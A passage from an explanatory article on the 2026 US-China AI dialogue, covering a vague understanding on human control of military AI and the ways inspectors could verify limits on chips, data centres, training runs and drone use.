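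The American government has set its own limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He presumably has in mind a verified cap on AI development. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also expects competition to continue, but thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside it.

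#### Humans in the decision

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave two versions of the understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later in the same interview, he said that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a general could order an offensive in the morning and let drones choose every target for the rest of the day. Even the first version might allow an officer to approve a person as a target after 20 seconds.

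Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, since neither army has to give up anything it is known to want.

### What inspectors could measure

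Verification is easiest at the largest AI data centres. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and satellites can detect the building and its heat. A few factories make nearly all such chips, so governments could register the chips as they are sold.

| What inspectors could check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, a register and spot checks | Smuggled chips, and the small ones in drones |
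| Data centres | Satellite images, heat and power use | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Records that the chips keep of their work | Better methods, stolen models and later changes |
| Human control of weapons | Sealed logs of operators' decisions | A software update in the middle of a war |

Inspectors cannot check a training run through a site visit alone. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat short pieces of the training to see whether the record was accurate. If 1% of a country's registered chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would not detect unregistered chips, because inspectors would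 draw only from the register.

Hidden chips matter less when a dangerous model needs many of them. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, a smuggler with 10,000 would need 900 days, and the other side might find out in time to respond. But if better methods reduce the compute needed by two thirds every year, the same 10,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days two years later. A limit on training compute would have to fall steadily to stay effective, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary research.

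Repeating parts of a run inside a sealed computer that both sides had examined could help protect trade and military secrets, but each side would need to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer.

Promises about weapons are much harder to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep sealed records of who ordered each attack, so that inspectors could open them if a dispute arose. The records could expose a violation afterwards if both sides kept them honestly and still cared about the agreement once fighting began.

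Ferguson's objection that AI treaties are nearly impossible to verify is therefore strong for drones, whose parts are cheap and widely available. It is weaker for the largest training runs, at least while they need buildings that satellites can find. An agreement on these runs would also need fewer members, since nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, whereas dozens of countries can build armed drones.
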